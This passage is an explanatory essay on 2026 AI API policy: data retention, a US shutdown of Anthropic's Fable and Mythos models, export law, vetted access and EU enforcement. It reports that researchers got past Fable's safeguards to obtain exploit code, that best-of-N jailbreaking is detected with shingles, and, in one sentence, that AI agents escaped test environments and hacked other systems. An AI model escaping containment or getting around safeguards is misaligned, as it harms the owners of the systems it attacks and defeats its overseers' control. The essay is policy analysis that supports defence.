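A small business is less likely to get the strongest protection, because that requires approval or a negotiated contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google can log flagged prompts from customers who accepted the standard online terms, and staff can read them. Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. The pupils of a two-person tutoring company have as much right to privacy as a bank's clients, even though the bank probably has more confidential information.

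### Compulsory retention for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* now lists three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Claude Opus 5.5 isn't on the list, so customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can still use it without retention.

The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out. Anthropic expected customers to dislike it and wrote in a risk report that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

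After complaints from regulated businesses, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention for Fable in September. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates this change, because Anthropic still keeps other customers' requests to these models for 30 days and the offer doesn't include Mythos.

OpenAI has no such general rule for its own API. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented continued zero data retention (ZDR) as an alternative to compulsory retention. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. If it is investigating a severe risk, its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

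Google may log prompts and answers from the Cyber Permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon for up to 30 days, though it stores these logs in the customer's own cloud environment. It also logs all requests to Claude Fable and Mythos and to recent GPT models sold through Google Cloud, unless the model's provider approves an exemption. A company with zero data retention at OpenAI therefore may not have the same protection when it buys the same model from Google.

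### Confidentiality and consent

Banks, hospitals and law firms often accept the safety argument but have their own duties. Customers told Anthropic that only their own trained staff could review some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A bank that lets another company store its data may also have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts.

The privacy argument concerns people who never agreed to have their logs kept. OpenAI argued that users should control what happens to their data, and quoted an editorial in which the Times had taken the same view. OpenAI also had an interest in limiting the evidence against it, but its argument about users is still valid. A few ChatGPT users tried to join the case to defend their privacy, and the court refused because they weren't parties to it. End users of products built on the API are in a worse position, since they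 may not know that OpenAI has their data.

Stored records can also leak or tempt an employee to read them. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open retained conversations from its covered models, and it records each access in a log that they can't alter. This makes snooping riskier for employees, but it doesn't stop a court from demanding the conversations. (Customers of unauthorised resellers don't have even these protections.)

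The case for retaining logs is strongest for models that could help someone carry out a serious attack, and much weaker for a cheap model that sorts complaints. Anthropic's rule roughly follows this distinction, but OpenAI's and Google's default retention periods apply to weak and strong models alike.

### Ways to keep less

A provider can check each request as it arrives and store nothing. This gives customers the most privacy, and the provider can still block an obvious request for malware. But it can't connect Houze's two questions or recheck old requests when it learns about a new kind of attack.

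It could instead store a summary, a classifier's score or a set of shingles, which are short overlapping pieces of text. With three-word shingles, "scan this server for open ports" becomes "scan this server", "this server for", "server for open" and "for open ports". Two prompts that share most of their shingles are probably versions of the same prompt, so shingles are useful for detecting best-of-N jailbreaking. Google creates anonymised shingles from its Argon logs. Shingles wouldn't connect Houze's questions, which have few words in common. A written summary might, but a reviewer couldn't check it against the original, and a summary such as "asked about HIV treatment" can reveal as much as the full conversation.

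Short retention keeps the full text of requests but limits how much is stored at once. A customer that sends 10,000 requests a day has about 300,000 in storage under a 30-day limit and 550,000 under a 55-day limit. Thirty days of logs would cover the whole three weeks in which a thief used METR's key, but not the Iranian propaganda campaign that OpenAI exposed, whose articles appeared over more than a year. An attacker can also wait 31 days between steps so that the logs never show two of them together.

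A court can also suspend the limit on how long logs are kept. If OpenAI kept everything from mid-April to 26 September 2025, it would have held about 1.7 million of the same customer's requests by the end.

The newest approach leaves the records with the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in stages from autumn 2026. Under this system, a customer can store its logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also gives OpenAI the type and severity of each alert, but not the text.

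This is probably the best compromise for a large company, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that it needs enough staff to deal with the alerts. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic would then be sending the warning to the culprit. OpenAI would at least know that something was wrong and could suspend the account, but its investigators would need the suspect's permission to read the evidence.

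If customers hold the logs themselves, a plaintiff could still demand them through a court, but would probably have to pursue each company separately instead of getting all their logs through one order against OpenAI.

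## Limits on who may use the strongest models

On 9 June 2026, the day its 30-day retention rule began, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government forced it to withdraw both. Everyone lost access, including customers who had paid their bills and followed the rules.

### A voluntary framework

The government became concerned in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only about 50 organisations got it at first, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The White House drafted an executive order on testing such models but cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Lawfare reports that critics thought the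 order would slow American companies in the race with China. Some also worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

President Donald Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with the government. Nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental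 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### The shutdown on 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public with classifiers meant to block hacking requests. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

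Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

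Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that Amazon's method had not exposed any unusual capability, because every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

Some critics suspected that a grudge motivated the order. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was.

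### What happened to API customers

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality as requests came in. Its identity checks covered only some accounts, and checking every account holder wouldn't have been enough. If an American company builds a tutoring app on Fable, Anthropic can't see whether the pupil asking a question is Canadian. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to consider whether they needed to check their own users' nationality.

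Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 by changing the model name in its requests. But a product tuned for Fable might give worse answers until its developers had tested and adjusted it.

One customer, an American legal software company called Legion, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm from losing Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That seems exaggerated, since Legion had managed without Fable until three days before the shutdown and its competitors had lost the model too. Still, no customer could have predicted the order or known how long it would last.

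The models became available again in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's platform the next day and was due to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's later.

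Fable returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and has Opus 4.8 answer instead. The classifier therefore inconveniences honest programmers to block a method that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new.

### OpenAI's limited release

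While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

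About 20 approved companies got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. OpenAI complied with the Trump administration's restrictions but wrote that it didn't think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model two days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

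Most API customers therefore waited 13 days. The wait disrupted them much less than the Fable shutdown did, because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on export law. Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. It also cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used that power before.

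Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, while the letter covered everyone who wasn't a US citizen or lawful resident. It is also unclear whether a provider exports anything when it answers a prompt.

US law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Boston gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague, that can count as an export to Canada. But this applies only if the engineer "releases" the technology, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release. Someone who uses Fable through an API sees its answers but never its weights or code. The department has also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

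Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because distillation can copy a model's skills from its answers. The essay persuasively compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export. Distillation normally takes thousands of answers or more, so it could justify limits on bulk use, but it is a weak reason to treat each answer to a Canadian programmer as an export. The government had a much better case for restricting foreign employees who worked with the weights.

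Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the courts little reason to settle the question quickly.

### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, had already made the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Several steps together created this system. After Commerce shut down Anthropic's models, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree when the White House asked it to delay its own. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

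Conner calls the shutdown a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. Strictly, the disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorises. Commerce acted under a different law, and OpenAI could in theory have refused the White House's request. But Conner is right in practice, because Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on two models and OpenAI waited for government approval before releasing a third.

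This system lacks the protections that a licensing law would normally provide. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Two months later it was still unclear which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review the decision.

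Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials publish the thresholds that trigger a review, much as they already publish the limits for chip exports, but keep the tests classified. API customers could then judge whether the government might delay a model they planned to use.

### Access for vetted customers

Since classifiers often can't tell permitted security testing from an attack, providers also check who the customer is. They relax some of the model's safeguards for customers who pass.

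OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. An unofficial summary by Claw Times describes three levels for GPT-5.5:

| Level | What the model will help with | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | General work, under the standard safeguards | Ordinary customers |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Checking code for flaws, analysing malware, testing fixes | Customers verified as doing defensive work |
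| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Simulated attacks and controlled tests of exploits | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview |

OpenAI also made versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards for organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

Anthropic offers Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It expanded access from about 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. But when Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, the government chose who could use it and listed the approved institutions in an annex to Lutnick's letter. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

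A customer can prove its identity more easily than its purpose. A firm that tests network security could show a contract with a client, but it would need a new contract for each job, and the provider can't easily check that the firm attacks only that client. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners". An organisation not on the list of partners couldn't tell from this what evidence it needed.

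Vetted customers are still subject to monitoring. Anthropic keeps their requests to Mythos for 30 days, and Google may do the same for its version of Gemini with relaxed cyber safeguards. If someone steals a vetted customer's key and gets the relaxed safeguards with it, those records can help the provider notice the theft.

### The European Commission's powers

European customers lost access to Fable because of a decision in Washington, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by this dependence on Washington. The European Commission can regulate general-purpose models, but it can't use that power to make an American company supply one.

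Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, the Commission can request API access or source code under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act.

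The Act doesn't require approval before a release, which makes it looser in that respect than the process OpenAI went through in June, when the government approved customers individually. But the Act's duties and penalties are public and apply to every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, whereas Lutnick's letter named two models from one company. The European process is fairer to providers and easier for customers to plan around, but it is likely to be slower in an emergency.

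In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission can do little about what happens before a model goes on sale.

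### Models that anyone can download

A provider's access controls don't work once someone has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computers. If downloadable models can hack as well as Fable, limits on Fable mainly inconvenience honest customers.

A developer can reduce a model's danger before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

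The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. If the model now fails the hardest and most dangerous tasks, the cut may matter more than that fraction suggests. But anyone who has the weights can try to teach the model the missing material, and Moonshot can't stop them.

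Governments can't easily restrict open-weight models. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one possible chokepoint, because large models need them to run quickly. The EU can order a provider to take an open-weight model off the market, but that doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

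The objection is convincing against the June shutdown. If Kimi K2.7 and several weaker American models could do what Fable did in Amazon's report, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. The objection is less convincing against limits on Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

### What a lead of some months is worth

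Even if downloadable models eventually catch up with Mythos, defenders can use the time before then to fix flaws. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in hospital software in June, and a downloadable model that can find it appears in December. If the software's maker takes two months to write a fix and hospitals take three to install it, they finish in November, a month before the downloadable model appears. A hospital that takes five months to install the fix finishes in January and is exposed for a month.

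To help defenders use this time, the June order set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate on searching for flaws and distributing fixes. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

How much these limits achieve depends on how long the restricted models stay ahead of open-weight ones. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American models, but the gap may be smaller in hacking than in other skills, and distillation can help them catch up. Slow organisations may not be ready before the gap closes.

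Defenders also need access to the model while the lead lasts. The June shutdown cut off Mythos 5's approved American users for two weeks, which is about 8% of a six-month lead. Partners abroad waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access on 30 June. The argument about time therefore supports keeping Mythos from the general public, but it counts against excluding defenders because of their nationality, since a security team in Toronto may find a flaw in software that hospitals in Boston also use.
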